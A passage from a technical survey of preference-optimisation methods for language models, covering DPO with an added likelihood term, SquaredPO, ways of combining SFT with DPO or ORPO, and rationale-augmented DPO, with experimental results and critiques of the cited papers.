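Displacement probably isn't the whole explanation, however. On ARC and MATH, the log-probability of chosen solutions barely rose under DPO but did not clearly fall, yet the likelihood term added 2.0 points on ARC and 5.3 on MATH.

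This setting also favours the term. The chosen solutions were correct and came mostly from the model itself, so they were better than its average output and worth imitating. Pang and colleagues say it's unclear whether the term is necessary when the responses come from other models, and they don't know how well their method would work on tasks without a clear best answer.

The sum of the two losses also did better than either alone when Misra and colleagues trained on summaries edited by strong simulated users.

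### The adversarial argument

Liu and colleagues give a theoretical reason for the term. To guard against estimated rewards that are too high for responses unlike those in the data, they choose the policy that does best against a pessimistic reward:

$$\max_\pi\min_r\Big\{\eta\Big(\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{base}}}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big)+\mathcal L_{\mathrm{pref}}(r)\Big\}.$$

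Here $\mathcal L_{\mathrm{pref}}(r)$ measures how badly a reward $r$ fits the preference labels. An imaginary adversary picks the reward that makes the policy look worst relative to a baseline, $\pi_{\mathrm{base}}$, but is penalised for departing from the labels. The adversary has little freedom where the labels are informative, but elsewhere it can assign low rewards, so the policy gains nothing by moving there. The constant $\eta$ sets the weight the adversary puts on harming the policy.

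The next steps are the same as in the argument that SFT learns a reward: swap the maximum and the minimum, then replace the reward with a log-ratio. The quantity to minimise becomes

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{DPO}}-\eta\beta\,\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{base}}}[\log\pi(y)]+\text{constant}.$$

If the baseline is the distribution of chosen responses, the second term is the SFT loss on those responses, with $\lambda=\eta\beta$. The likelihood term therefore comes from the adversary.

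Liu and colleagues prove that the resulting policy's shortfall against any target policy that the data cover shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the number of pairs. The proof assumes that the true reward belongs to the set of rewards under consideration and that every reward in this set lies between 0 and some limit $R$. The data must cover comparisons between the target policy and the baseline, but need not cover every possible response. The swap also requires the set of rewards to be compact and to behave like a convex set.

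These conditions are hard to meet with a real language model. The rewards that a neural network can express through its log-probabilities need not form a convex set, and ordinary training puts no limit on them. The bound also contains the factor $(1+e^R)^2$, which is about 22,000 for $R=5$. The theorem sets both $\eta$ and $\beta$ in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$, so $\lambda$ should shrink like $1/N$. The theorem therefore doesn't justify any particular constant, such as the 0.005 used in the experiments.

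In a small example from the paper, responses a, b and c have true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the data contain only one comparison, in which a is preferred to b. As in the similar example from Zeng and colleagues, the DPO loss can reach its minimum even if the policy often gives c. Adding the SFT term makes the policy give only a, but it would do the same if c were the best response, because c is not in the data. Pessimism about unseen responses therefore helps when they are mostly bad, but hurts when the model already writes better responses than those in the dataset.

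The gains on chat models were small. GPT-4 preferred the model trained with the term to the plain DPO model in 56% of comparisons for one Zephyr model and 54% for another. With 150 prompts each, either result could be due to chance. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-controlled win rate rose from 21.2% to 23.3% for the first model and from 15.4% to 15.5% for the second. In a separate test on mathematics and coding, GSM8K accuracy rose from 45.3% to 49.9%, while ARC-Challenge and the standard version of a Python programming benchmark hardly changed.

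### A sweep of the coefficient, and cases against the term

Yuan and colleagues tested the term as an alternative to HyPO, their method of clipping the reference log-ratio. They trained Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback with $\lambda$ set to 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and 0.03 gave the best result on AlpacaEval 2.

| Training | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Held-out pairs with the chosen response more probable |
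|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 24.3 | 21.9 | 55.9 |
| DPO with the likelihood term, $\lambda=0.03$ | 26.1 | 21.9 | 56.3 |
| HyPO | 28.8 | 28.5 | 60.4 |

The gain of 1.8 points is probably an overestimate, because the researchers picked the best of five coefficients on the same benchmark that the table reports. The raw win rate didn't change. If the coefficient of 0.03 applies to a per-token average, the term was also very weak and would have added about 2% to the initial upward push on a 300-token response at $\beta=0.01$. Larger coefficients gave lower scores.

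Razin and colleagues point out that DPO has improved many chat models despite displacement. This suggests that displacement is often harmless on general chat data, so there may be little to fix.

Like SFT, the term can make the model worse when the chosen responses are worse than what the model already writes. In the earlier example of a strong model trained on chosen responses from a weaker source and rejected ones from an even weaker source, the first DPO step at $\beta=0.1$ raises average quality, and the first SFT step lowers it. With summed log-probabilities, the two effects cancel at $\lambda\approx0.08$, so the first step would lower average quality at any larger value. As the pairs become well ordered, the DPO gradient shrinks, and a smaller $\lambda$ can also start to lower quality.

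A developer who chose DPO because the chosen responses were too weak for SFT shouldn't add a likelihood term, since that would bring SFT back. The chosen responses were too weak for SFT on the Llama models that Geng and colleagues trained, for example.

In other cases, it makes sense to look for near-identical pairs first, since removing them addresses a cause of harmful displacement. If the model's samples still get worse as the chosen responses lose probability, the developer can try per-token coefficients of 0.03, 0.2 and 1, which cover the range that has worked in published experiments. The higher values are most likely to suit verified solutions to reasoning problems. The developer should compare the runs on held-out prompts rather than on the final benchmark, and should not choose the run with the highest log-probability of chosen responses, because a large enough $\lambda$ will always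 score highest on that measure.

### Changing the divergence instead

Pipano and colleagues try to prevent displacement without a second loss or a new coefficient. They replace the KL penalty in the original goal with a penalty of the form

$$\beta\sum_y\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,f\!\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right).$$

For the KL divergence, $f(t)=t\log t$, which is lowest at $t=1/e\approx0.37$. Pipano and colleagues show that, because the DPO loss involves only the responses in the data, it also follows from a faulty objective whose penalty covers only those responses. If some response outside the data has a reward at least as high as any in the data, every optimal policy for the faulty objective cuts the probability of each response in the data to at most 0.37 times its original value. They prove that preventing displacement requires $f$ to have its minimum at 1 or above, but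 not that this condition is sufficient.

Their choice is $f(t)=\tfrac12(\log t)^2$, which is lowest at $t=1$. The resulting loss, SquaredPO, has the same form as DPO, but it divides each log-ratio by the probability ratio itself:

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\,\frac{\log t_w}{t_w}-\beta\,\frac{\log t_l}{t_l}\right),\qquad t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

A response that loses probability has a small $t$, so its term grows very quickly. Suppose $\beta=0.01$, the chosen response's log-probability is unchanged and the rejected response's has fallen by 6. The DPO margin is only 0.06, so DPO would keep pushing almost as hard as at the start. The corresponding quantity in SquaredPO is about 24, so the push has practically stopped. The rejected response never has to fall very far, which also limits how much it can lower the chosen response's log-probability.

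In the experiment with Reddit summaries, chosen responses still lost probability under SquaredPO, but less than under DPO. Of the responses whose probability fell in the first epoch, only 4.2% kept losing probability in every later epoch. GPT-4 compared each trained model's summaries with those of the original model.

| Epochs | SquaredPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8 | 51.8 |
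| 2 | 50.6 | 45.0 |
| 4 | 51.0 | 34.7 |

SquaredPO prevented the damage that long DPO training caused. But it never did much better than the original model, and a method that hardly changed the model would get similar scores. After one epoch, DPO scored slightly higher than SquaredPO on the summaries and on AlpacaEval 2, though within the margin of error. Pipano and colleagues used a standard DPO $\beta$ without tuning it for SquaredPO, so a better setting may exist. On these results, stopping DPO after one epoch would have worked about as well as changing the divergence.

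## Using separate demonstrations and preference pairs together

Many developers have demonstrations and preference pairs that come from different sources and cover different prompts. For instance, UltraChat supplies about 208,000 dialogues to imitate, and UltraFeedback supplies about 61,000 preference pairs. A developer can run SFT on the demonstrations and then DPO on the pairs, train on both datasets at once, or use a single loss that combines the two methods.

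### SFT first, then DPO

Developers usually run SFT before DPO. In 2023, the developers of Zephyr ran SFT on UltraChat and then DPO on UltraFeedback. *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning* (Fernando, Shen and colleagues, 2024) names Phi-3 and Llama 3 as later models trained in this order. The Olmo 3 developers (2025) kept the order and added reinforcement learning at the end, and the Instella-MoE developers (2026) also ran DPO as a separate stage.

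SFT gives DPO a starting point and a reference model. The starting point matters because a pretrained model often continues a question instead of answering it. Suppose SFT raises the log-probability of each token in a 100-token answer by 0.2, adding 20 to the log-probability of the whole answer. Ideal DPO with $\beta=0.1$ could produce the same shift from a reward gap of 2, but only if the data contained pairs comparing an answer with a non-answer. Preference datasets rarely contain such pairs, because both responses are normally attempts at an answer.

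The SFT stage doesn't need to be large. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on between 1% and 100% of UltraChat and then applied DPO and seven other preference losses to each resulting model. Every loss did worse on the pretrained model than after full SFT. But SFT on 5% to 10% of the dialogues, or roughly 10,000 to 20,000, was enough for most losses to reach at least 95% of the AlpacaEval 2 score they achieved after full SFT.

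Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned the settings for each loss on the model with full SFT and reused them for the other models, which puts the pretrained model at a disadvantage. AlpacaEval 2 tests general requests, so these figures don't show that a developer could drop 90% of the demonstrations when they teach something specialised, such as a programming language.

### Choosing the reference model

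When no SFT model is available, Rafailov and colleagues advise making one by SFT on the chosen responses. They reason that the preference pairs came from a model the developer doesn't have, and that training on the chosen responses brings the pretrained model closer to it. Fernando and colleagues follow this advice in experiments where DPO comes before SFT.

Otherwise, the SFT model is the standard reference model. This seems a little odd, because DPO then penalises departures from the model it is meant to improve. In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) tested whether a weaker penalty or a better reference model would help. They ran DPO on UltraFeedback, starting from two 7-billion-parameter SFT models, Tülu 2 and the Mistral model behind Zephyr.

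Weakening the penalty by lowering $\beta$ helped up to a point. Zephyr and the original Tülu 2 DPO model both used $\beta=0.1$. For Mistral, lowering $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.01 raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 14.0 to 16.3, but at 0.005 the score fell to 12.4. Tülu 2 did best at 0.02 and produced degenerate text at 0.005. A smaller $\beta$ also made responses longer, because training reduced the probability of the token that ends a response. Without a reference model, Mistral scored 12.8 and its responses were about twice as long as those from the best DPO model.

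In the other test, Liu and colleagues used a stronger reference model but still started training from the SFT model. The table gives the best AlpacaEval 2 score across values of $\beta$.

| Reference model | Its own score | Mistral after DPO | Tülu 2 after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| The SFT model itself | 7.57 (Mistral), 8.50 (Tülu 2) | 16.25 | 10.46 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 20.55 | 20.25 | 7.85 |
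| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 34.40 | 15.37 | 11.17 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that a stronger reference model helps only when it is similar to the model being trained. Mistral did best with another Mistral model as the reference, and Tülu 2, which derives from Llama 2, did best with a Llama model. Four combinations are limited evidence for this conclusion, especially as Tülu 2 gained only 0.7 points, and they had no measure of similarity that could predict the results.

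The one large gain may also have a simpler explanation. When the reference model isn't the starting point, margins don't start at zero. With a large $\beta$, training changes the policy strongly until it separates the two responses about as well as the reference model does, and then nearly stops, so the reference model acts partly as a teacher. This would explain why the best $\beta$ rose to 1 and why Mistral ended up just below its reference model's score. A developer who could use that reference model would have done slightly better by deploying it without any training. For most purposes, then, the SFT model remains the sensible reference, and tuning $\beta$ is a better use of time than looking for a replacement.

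### What the second stage can undo

Suppose a model has a single parameter, which sets how often it answers in a formal tone, whatever the prompt. Demonstrators are formal half the time, but raters prefer the formal answer in 90% of comparisons. Ideal SFT makes the model formal 50% of the time. Ideal DPO makes it formal 90% of the time if $\beta=1$ and the reference model is formal half the time. If both stages run to completion, the result depends only on the later one.

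Minimising the average of the two losses would instead make the model formal 70% of the time. The average loss is then 0.61, compared with 0.69 if training ends with SFT and 0.76 if it ends with DPO. More steps in either stage won't remove this difference.

Fernando and colleagues compare sequential and joint training by a weighted sum of the two losses, with weight $\alpha$ on the DPO loss and $1-\alpha$ on the SFT loss. For a model whose logits are linear in its parameters, with bounded features, they construct datasets on which DPO followed by SFT stays a fixed distance above the lowest possible weighted loss. This holds for every $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 and any sufficiently large number of steps $T$ in each stage. With joint training, the gap shrinks at a rate of $\log T/\sqrt T$.

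The theorem shows that such datasets exist, but not that real ones behave this way. It also covers the less common order, in which somebody fine-tunes a finished chat model on new demonstrations. In practice, the second stage is usually short and has a low learning rate, so it rarely erases everything learned in the first. In the one-parameter example, a developer could reach the joint optimum by stopping the second stage at the right moment, but with billions of parameters, the path from one optimum towards the other will generally miss the joint optimum.

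A more basic objection is that a developer may not want a low SFT loss at the end. DPO is meant to move the model away from the demonstrators' habits where raters dislike them, and 90% formal answers may be right. Forgetting is a problem when the demonstrations teach something that the pairs don't cover. If the demonstrations include database queries and the pairs are all casual conversation, the reference model can't preserve the skill of writing queries, because the DPO loss compares the trained model with the reference model only on responses in the preference data.

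### Alternating between the losses

The obvious way to train on both datasets is to minimise $\alpha\mathcal L_{\mathrm{DPO}}+(1-\alpha)\mathcal L_{\mathrm{SFT}}$, with a batch from each dataset at every step. Fernando and colleagues object that this needs a lot of memory, because the program must hold the intermediate results of both computations. They propose two methods that use less memory by updating the model on one loss at a time.

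At each update, ALRIGHT takes a DPO step on a batch of pairs with probability $\alpha$, and otherwise takes an SFT step on a batch of demonstrations. The average step is the same as for the weighted sum, so the method converges to the same optimum.

MAXRIGHT picks the loss that is further from its best value. The developer first trains on each loss separately to estimate the lowest values, $\mathcal L^*_{\mathrm{DPO}}$ and $\mathcal L^*_{\mathrm{SFT}}$. The program then compares

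$$\alpha\,(\mathcal L_{\mathrm{DPO}}-\mathcal L^*_{\mathrm{DPO}})\quad\text{and}\quad(1-\alpha)\,(\mathcal L_{\mathrm{SFT}}-\mathcal L^*_{\mathrm{SFT}})$$

and takes a step on the larger. If the DPO loss is 0.20 above its minimum and the SFT loss 0.10 above, then with $\alpha=0.5$ the next step is a DPO step, and with $\alpha=0.25$ it is an SFT step. This balances the two shortfalls instead of minimising their sum. In the example with formal answers, the balance point at $\alpha=0.5$ is about 71.5%, close to the 70% from the sum.

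Comparing the losses at every step is slow, so the program can compare them every $k$ steps and reuse the most recent values in between. Comparing them only every 1,000 steps made the model oscillate between the two objectives.

In the main experiment, Fernando and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on GPT-4's answers to general instructions and on human preferences about helpful and harmless dialogue. MMLU measures knowledge with multiple-choice questions. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4-Turbo preferred the model's response to one from the preference test set. For the sequential runs, the three columns correspond to SFT-to-DPO ratios of 3:1, 2:2 and 1:3.

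| Method | MMLU, $\alpha=0.25$ | MMLU, 0.5 | MMLU, 0.75 | Win rate, 0.25 | Win rate, 0.5 | Win rate, 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 73.2 | 72.8 | 72.7 | 57.2 | 65.6 | 59.4 |
| Weighted sum | 73.5 | 73.4 | 72.3 | 81.9 | 84.2 | 88.4 |
| ALRIGHT | 74.7 | 72.7 | 75.5 | 88.3 | 85.8 | 87.3 |
| MAXRIGHT | 72.4 | 73.4 | 74.2 | 86.6 | 86.1 | 83.8 |

The gain in win rate is large, at 20 to 31 points for the two new methods. If the sequential runs ended with SFT, as in the theorem, much of this gain may come from later training no longer overwriting the effects of DPO, and a developer who already runs DPO last should expect a smaller gain. The MMLU results are much weaker. The paper describes the two methods as consistently better than the baselines on MMLU, but each scored below sequential training at one of the three weights.

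The weighted sum did about as well as the alternating methods on win rate, so the benefit comes from training on both datasets together, and alternating only reduces the time and memory this takes. On Llama-3-8B, the weighted sum took up to 58% longer than sequential training, while alternating added very little time. Part of the weighted sum's extra time presumably comes from processing two batches per step. A developer who prefers the sum can avoid most of the extra memory use by computing the two gradients one after the other and adding them before updating the model.

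Both forms of joint training are difficult in practice because SFT and DPO normally need different learning rates. Gorbatovski and colleagues used $6\times10^{-6}$ for SFT and at most $10^{-6}$ for the preference training that followed. With one learning rate for both, the developer has to rescale one of the losses, and $\alpha$ then no longer means the same thing across projects.

### One reward for both datasets

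Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, combine the datasets at an earlier point. They look for a single reward function $R$ that explains both what demonstrators write and what raters prefer:

$$\max_R\;\; w\,\mathbb E_{\text{demonstrations}}\big[\log\pi_R(y\mid x)\big]+\mathbb E_{\text{pairs}}\big[\log\sigma\big(R(x,y_w)-R(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

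Here $w$ is the weight on demonstrations, and $\pi_R$ is the best policy for the usual KL-penalised objective, with $R$ as the reward and the initial model as the reference. The policy must be the best one for the current reward, so it can't fit the demonstrations directly. With $w=0$, the problem reduces to ordinary RLHF. Writing the reward as a log-ratio and dropping the requirement that the policy be the best one for that reward gives DPO plus a likelihood term on the demonstrations. This loss is related to the combined loss for chosen responses.

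The full method alternates between using reinforcement learning to improve the policy for the current reward and updating the reward model. Each update makes the reward fit the preference labels better, raises it for demonstrations and lowers it for the policy's own samples. Contrasting demonstrations with the policy's samples resembles SPIN, except that a separate reward model learns to distinguish them.

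Li and colleagues give a small example of how pooling changes the estimate. A prompt has two possible responses that are equally good, so the right probability for each is 0.5. Out of 100 demonstrations, 50 give the first response, and out of 10 comparisons, the first response wins 6. With only two responses and $\beta=1$, a demonstration and a comparison are equally informative, so the pooled estimate is

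$$\frac{50+6}{100+10}\approx0.51.$$

Training in sequence gives a different answer. SFT sets the probability at 0.5, and the preference stage then multiplies the odds by 6/4, which raises the probability to 0.6. The ten noisy comparisons therefore outweigh the hundred demonstrations. Over repeated trials with fresh data, the sequential estimate would typically be off by about 16 percentage points and the pooled one by about 5. A smaller $\beta$ makes the sequential error larger. At $\beta=0.1$, ideal DPO would multiply the odds by $1.5^{10}$ and give the first response a probability of 98%.

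The example is a good warning about small preference datasets, but it assumes that demonstrators and raters express the same rewards with the same amount of randomness. Suppose that demonstrators give the first response 70% of the time and raters prefer it in 70% of comparisons. With unlimited data, pooling gives that response a probability of 0.70, while the sequence gives it about 0.84. The pooled result is right if the aim is to describe what people do, but most developers collect preferences to improve on the demonstrators, and for that purpose 0.84 is the intended result.

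In experiments with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, 10,000 demonstrations and 5,000 preference pairs, the joint method had an average reward of 1.17 according to a separate reward model. Standard RLHF scored 0.71, DPO with the demonstration term 0.75 and plain DPO 0.46. The theory predicts an advantage in settings like this one, where pairs are scarce.

With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and the full UltraChat and UltraFeedback datasets, the differences were small. The average score over six benchmarks was 63.2 for DPO, 64.3 for DPO with the demonstration term and 64.8 for the joint method. The demonstration term's gain came entirely from TruthfulQA. It is also hard to attribute to the demonstrations, because the term's weight was 0.0001, and raising it to 0.01 lowered the average to 63.5.

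The joint method lacks much of DPO's appeal because it needs a reward model and fresh samples throughout training. It is most worth considering when preference pairs are few and the developer is already set up for reinforcement learning.

### ORPO and the case for separate stages

Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), which Hong, Lee and Thorne introduced in *ORPO* (2024), goes furthest in merging the stages. It starts from a pretrained model and needs neither an SFT stage nor a reference model. As *RainbowPO* (2024) writes it out, the method first averages log-probability over the tokens of a response,

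$$p_\theta(y\mid x)=\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\Big),$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. The loss for a pair, with $p_w$ and $p_l$ for the chosen and rejected responses, is

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{ORPO}}=-\log p_w-\kappa\,\log\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p_w}{1-p_w}-\log\frac{p_l}{1-p_l}\right).$$

The first term is the SFT loss on the chosen response, averaged over its tokens. The second term compares the odds of the two responses and is weighted by $\kappa$. Papers usually call this weight $\lambda$, and some code calls it beta, although it has a different role from DPO's $\beta$. The standard loss does not use separate demonstrations, so the chosen responses serve as both the demonstrations and the preferred responses in the pairs.

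Hong and colleagues chose odds over probabilities because odds separate the two responses more gently. If $p_w$ is 0.5 and training aims for a difference of 2 inside the logistic function, $p_l$ has to fall to 0.12 with log-odds, but to 0.07 with log-probabilities. They argue that pushing $p_l$ down so strongly easily damages a model without prior SFT.

Gorbatovski and colleagues tested whether merging the stages makes the model worse. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback alone and used its chosen responses for the SFT stage, so extra data can't explain the differences between versions. They searched over learning rates for each version and kept the total amount of training similar.

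| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 6.7 | 3.5 |
| ORPO from the pretrained model | 14.8 | 8.4 |
| SFT, then ORPO with its SFT term | 13.4 | 7.7 |
| SFT, then ORPO without its SFT term | 24.1 | 15.3 |
| SFT, then DPO | 23.4 | 17.5 |

Moving SFT into its own stage raised ORPO's score by more than nine points and brought it level with DPO on AlpacaEval 2. But adding an SFT stage did not help when the SFT term stayed in the loss afterwards, so the improvement came from finishing SFT before preference training began.

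The preference term doesn't keep the chosen response likely any more than DPO does. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that the SFT term is redundant because the preference term already contains $-\log p_w$, but other parts of the expanded expression cancel its effect. If $p_w=p_l$, for example, the preference term is 0.69 whether both probabilities are 0.5 or 0.05.

The size of the SFT term is a more convincing explanation. With $\kappa=1$ and $p_w=p_l=0.5$, the SFT and preference terms push the chosen response upwards equally hard, whereas the likelihood term that worked for Pang and colleagues on reasoning problems added only about 7% to DPO's initial push. SFT on these chosen responses scores 6.7 on AlpacaEval 2, so a strong pull towards them throughout training would probably hold the score down. The search also stopped at $\kappa=1$, the best value tried, so one-stage ORPO might have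 done better with a larger $\kappa$.

Once every method has a separate SFT stage, the choice of preference loss matters much less. Gorbatovski and colleagues gave ORPO's preference term a scaling factor like DPO's $\beta$ and tuned all the losses after SFT on UltraChat. On AlpacaEval 2, ORPO scored 28.3, DPO scored 26.8, and two other losses that compare responses in pairs scored 27.7 and 28.2. Four losses that evaluate each response separately scored only 20.8 to 23.2. Liu and colleagues report that ORPO's published advantage over Zephyr disappears when DPO uses a better $\beta$ than 0.1.

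ORPO does save the memory for a reference model, but computing the reference log-probabilities before DPO starts saves nearly as much.

### Choosing a procedure

SFT on the demonstrations followed by DPO on the pairs is a good default:

1. Run SFT first, perhaps with a lower learning rate than usual. For general conversation, 10,000 to 20,000 demonstrations may be enough, but use all of those that teach a specific skill.
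2. Run DPO with the SFT model as both the starting point and the reference model. Try $\beta$ at 0.1, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01, and stop lowering it when responses become repetitive or much longer.
3. Test the skills that only the demonstrations cover before and after DPO. If one gets clearly worse, repeat the DPO stage and replace about a quarter of its steps with SFT steps on demonstrations of that skill.
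4. If new demonstrations arrive after DPO, don't run SFT on them alone. Alternate them with the old preference pairs, since this is the order in which forgetting is best documented.

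## Adding written rationales to the loss

A preference label records which response a rater preferred but not why. In the example of the professor's email, the label would be the same whether the rater liked the polite answer for its tone, its template or its length. A rationale is a written explanation that can supply the reason.

The word "rationale" is used for two largely unrelated methods. Some developers give each preference pair an explanation of why the chosen response is better, and also train the model to write that explanation. Others put reasoning inside the responses, so that each response is a rationale followed by an answer, and apply DPO to the whole text.

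### Training on explanations of the preference

Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, introduced a loss for explanations, rationale-DPO. They start from the probability that a rater prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ and also gives the explanation $\rho$. The chain rule of probability splits it into two factors:

$$P(y_w\succ y_l,\,\rho\mid x)=P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)\;P(\rho\mid x,\,y_w\succ y_l).$$

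DPO already has a formula for the first factor, $\sigma(m_\theta)$. For the other, Just and colleagues use the probability that the model in training writes $\rho$ after reading the prompt, both responses and the label. Taking negative logarithms and adding a weight $\gamma$ gives

$$\mathcal L=-\,\mathbb E\big[\log\sigma(m_\theta)+\gamma\log\pi_\theta(\rho\mid x,\,y_w\succ y_l)\big].$$

The added term is an SFT loss that uses the written rationale as the demonstration. Setting its weight $\gamma$ to 0 gives plain DPO, and the chain rule alone gives $\gamma=1$.

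One record in the paper concerns a question about which organs secrete hormones that help the body stay in balance. The chosen answer names the kidneys, and the explanation praises it for answering directly and criticises the other answer for excessive detail. The model meets this record in two forms:

| Part of the loss | What the model reads | What training does |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | The question | Raises the chosen answer relative to the rejected one |
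| Explanation | The question, both answers, the label and a request to explain it | Raises the probability of the explanation |

Once the model is in use, it reads only the question and writes only an answer.

In their formula for the explanation, Just and colleagues assume that the best policy for the KL-penalised goal would give an explanation the same probability as the raters would. The derivation of DPO shows that this policy encodes the raters' rewards, but it doesn't show that the policy would explain preferences as the raters do.

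Because the explanations have their own prompt, a model able to represent any distribution could learn to write them perfectly and still answer the original questions exactly as it would after plain DPO. A likelihood term on the chosen response, by contrast, changes the optimal policy. If explanations improve a real model's answers, they must do so through the parameters that the two tasks share.

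### The weight on the explanation

The explanation term adds $\gamma\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\rho\mid x,\,y_w\succ y_l)$ to the usual DPO step. At $\beta=0.1$, the DPO weight on each response falls from 0.05 at the start, when the margin is zero, to 0.0018 at a margin of 4. Just and colleagues used $\gamma=2$ in their main experiments. If the explanation's log-probability is a sum over tokens, as in their formula, its weight is 40 times that of a response at the start and about 1,100 times at a margin of 4. If their code averages over tokens instead, each token of an 80-token explanation has a weight of 0.025, which is half of a response's weight at the start and 14 times as much at a margin of 4.

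Either way, once the model orders the pairs well, training is mostly SFT on explanations. These explanations are short comparisons of two texts, which users rarely ask for.

The paper tests values of $\gamma$ from 1 to 10, and the results differ little. With Mistral-7B as the starting model, rationale-DPO won between 60% and 66% of comparisons with DPO at every value. This is probably because common optimisers rescale the gradient, so raising the weight changes little once the explanations dominate. Values far below 1 would have been more informative. The example run in Just and colleagues' published code uses $\gamma=0.001$, which is 2,000 times smaller than the value in the paper. If applied to a summed log-probability, this would be only 2% of the initial weight on a response.

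### What the experiments found

Just and colleagues took up to 12,000 pairs from each of two datasets, Orca DPO Pairs and UltraFeedback, and trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Most results are for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, which also wrote the rationales. They first trained each model with SFT on the chosen responses, then for one epoch with DPO or rationale-DPO. GPT-4o compared the models' answers to 512 test prompts.

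On Orca, DPO needed about 9,000 pairs to win 60% of comparisons with the SFT model. Rationale-DPO reached the same rate with 3,000 and went above 66% with more pairs. On UltraFeedback, DPO's win rate fell as the dataset grew, and rationale-DPO again did better. In direct comparisons, a rationale-DPO model trained on 1,000 Orca pairs beat a DPO model trained on 11,000. Adding the rationale term to ORPO also helped, with 55% wins against 43% for plain ORPO.

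Training with rationales reduces the number of labelled pairs needed, but not necessarily the computing time. The model has to process both responses again for the explanation task, which roughly doubles the text it processes for each pair.

The average response lengths raise a more serious question about the win rates. The dataset lengths are in characters, and the output lengths presumably are too.

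| Dataset | Chosen responses | Rejected responses | DPO model's output | Rationale-DPO model's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orca | 784 | 978 | 2,021 | 364 |
| UltraFeedback | 1,305 | 1,124 | 2,066 | 1,299 |

The chosen responses in Orca were shorter than the rejected ones, yet the DPO model's answers were about twice as long as either. The rationale-DPO model's answers were less than half as long as the chosen responses.

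The explanations could have shortened the answers because they often praise brevity. All three high-level explanations printed in the paper criticise the rejected response for unnecessary material. But these explanations are also only about 310 to 440 characters long, and a model that spends most of its training on such texts may simply learn to write at that length.

Shorter answers also had an advantage with the judge, GPT-4o, which had to choose the response that was "more helpful, harmless, and concise". Some of the wins for rationale-DPO therefore probably reflect length. Rationale-DPO was only slightly ahead on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge that doesn't use this judge. It scored 35.7% against 34.9% after training on Orca, and 33.1% against 31.5% after training on UltraFeedback.

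The length-controlled scores on AlpacaEval 2 are better evidence. Rationale-DPO scored higher than DPO with both Mistral and Llama-3. The average response lengths of all the models, including the untrained ones, were between 1,627 and 1,899, so the fivefold difference in length did not recur. However, the published instructions for running AlpacaEval 2 use the model trained with $\gamma=0.001$. If the reported scores come from such models, they support giving the explanation term a very small weight and provide little evidence about $\gamma=2$.

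The size of the advantage is also uncertain. Rationale-DPO with high-level explanations won 57% of comparisons with DPO in the test of $\gamma$ on Mistral-7B-Instruct and 76% in a test of training length. The paper doesn't explain the difference. With Zephyr, which had already been trained with DPO, high-level explanations won 55% to 58% of comparisons, while detailed ones only matched DPO.

### Shuffled and reversed explanations

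To test whether the quality of explanations matters, Just and colleagues trained two more models on bad ones. For the first, they shuffled the detailed explanations across the dataset, so that each pair came with an explanation of some other pair. This model won fewer than 1% of comparisons with a model trained on the original explanations. For the second, they reversed the meaning of the high-level explanations, and this model won 10% of comparisons and lost 87%.

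The model trained on shuffled explanations lost 99% of its comparisons with rationale-DPO, which suggests that training damaged it. If irrelevant explanations merely added nothing, it should have performed about as well as plain DPO, which wins roughly 40% of the same comparisons. A plausible reason is that training on explanations unrelated to the preceding text teaches the model to ignore its prompt, and $\gamma=2$ weights the explanations heavily. The test therefore shows that irrelevant explanations are harmful, but it doesn't measure how much good ones help.

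Reversing the meaning is a much better test because it leaves the length, format and most of the vocabulary unchanged. The result is evidence that the content of explanations affects a model's answers. But if the original explanations praised short answers, the reversed ones praised long answers, and the judge's instruction would again have widened the gap. The paper also doesn't compare either model with plain DPO, so it doesn't show whether reversed explanations are worse than none.

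The original explanations weren't all accurate, either. Mistral wrote both a high-level and a detailed explanation for the record about the kidneys. According to the high-level explanation, the rejected answer gives too much detail, but according to the detailed one, it gives too little because it doesn't name any hormones. At least one of these explanations must be wrong.

### The information-theoretic argument

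Just and colleagues also argue from information theory that explanations should reduce the number of pairs a model needs. Write $Z$ for the label, $S$ for the prompt with its two responses, and $R$ for the explanation. Their main theorem bounds the generalisation error, the gap between a model's loss on its training data and its loss on new data. With $n$ records, the bounds with and without explanations are

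$$\sqrt{\frac{2v^2}{n}\big(I(\theta;Z)+\delta+\eta\big)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sqrt{\frac{2v^2}{n}\big(I(\theta;Z)+I(\theta;S\mid Z)\big)}.$$

Here $v$ describes how widely the loss varies, and the mutual information $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The constant $\eta$ limits the entropy of the explanation once the label is known, and $\delta$ limits what the model learns from $S$ beyond the label and the explanation. If the $I(\theta;Z)$ terms are about equal, explanations lower the bound when $\delta+\eta$ is less than $I(\theta;S\mid Z)$.

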